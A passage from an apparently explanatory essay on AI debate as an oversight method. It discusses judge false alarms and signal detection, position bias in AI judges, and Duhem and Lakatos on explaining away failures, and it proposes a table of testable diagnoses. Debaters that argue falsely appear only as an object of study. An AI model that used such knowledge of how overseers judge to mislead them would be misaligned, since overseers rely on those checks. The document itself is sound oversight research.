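| Concise | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a false check | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

These figures come from the condition in which the evidence didn't name the restaurant it described. Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseers detected errors as well as before but had become more suspicious. Someone who saw only the accuracy might instead blame a weak judge and replace it with a more capable one. One remedy, labeling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it was about, cut one model's rejections of correct recommendations from 96% to 65% with the most elaborate account. Two Claude Opus models changed little whatever account they saw.

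The rise in false alarms is clear, but the steady d′ is less certain. The overseers caught almost every error, and a rate of 100% makes d′ infinite unless the formula is corrected. There were about 285 wrong recommendations at each level of detail, and missing just one in the bottom row would have lowered its d′ from 2.68 to about 2.3. Because the errors were so easy to catch, the results can't show whether a long account also makes subtle errors harder to catch, a question Chen and colleagues leave open. Signal detection is useful in a debate experiment only if the judge sometimes misses errors as well as raising false alarms.

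In ordinary debate, where the judge picks one of two opposing answers, a comparable bias is to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the transcript. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges often had this bias, and more so in debate than in other procedures. Randomising the order keeps the bias from favouring the correct or incorrect answer on average, but the bias still lowers accuracy.

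### How a diagnosis can become an excuse

Even with good controls, someone who believes in debate can always blame a failure on something other than debate. Pierre Duhem described the general problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. When a prediction fails, the physicist can conclude from logic alone that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

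A debate experiment likewise tests the method together with assumptions about the judge, the debaters and the questions. Researchers have attributed disappointing results to disputable answer keys, unskilled debaters, debaters reluctant to lie, and AI judges with no practice at judging. Good evidence supports several of these explanations, but if researchers can always turn to one of them, no result could count against debate.

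Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, thought scientists were entitled to protect a central idea by revising the assumptions around it. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he called a research programme progressive if such revisions led to new predictions and some of those came true, and degenerating if scientists only explained away each failure after it happened.

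When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet instead of Newton's theory of gravity and calculated where the planet should be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later attributed an oddity in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Blaming an unseen planet was reasonable both times because astronomers could test the explanation by searching for the planet.

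### What a diagnosis has to predict

A diagnosis of a failed debate experiment should likewise say what will happen when researchers change the part at fault.

| Diagnosis | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge missed good arguments | A better judge gains more from the same transcripts | Her lead is no larger than it was without the debates |
| The debaters argued badly | The same judge does better with stronger debaters | Accuracy stays flat as the debaters improve |
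| The set-up was faulty | Accuracy rises once the researchers correct the fault | The result is the same after the correction |
| The method failed | Accuracy stays low with the best available judge and debaters | Either replacement removes the failure |

For these predictions, experimenters need to specify how large the improvement must be, how many verdicts will test it, and which judge or debater counts as better. They need to specify validity checks like the one in the code pilots just as precisely.

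Some diagnoses have already faced this kind of test. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had argued badly. Khan and colleagues' results with stronger models support that diagnosis, but their pilot also succeeded with ordinary GPT-4, which weakens the support. Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that AI judges need training in judging is testable too, but they didn't say how much training is needed or how large a gain to expect, so if an attempt failed, someone could always argue that the judges needed more training.

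Roger made a more exact prediction, giving a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY if the adviser had been trained by reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues later found that open consultancy did better than open debate on tasks with a hidden passage. They had not trained their consultants this way, so the result doesn't settle his prediction.

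Testing many judges can also produce a false positive. Suppose debate has no effect and researchers run ten separate experiments, each with a different judge. At the usual threshold, each experiment has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in debate's favour, so the chance of at least one is about 22%. A team that reported only that experiment could claim to have found a good enough judge. It should report all ten and test the successful judge again on new debates.

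Lakatos set no deadline for giving up on a research programme, since one that has stalled for years may still recover. Researchers who blame the judge therefore have to set their own limit. Before they start, they have to state which judges they will try and what result from the best one would make them stop blaming the judge.
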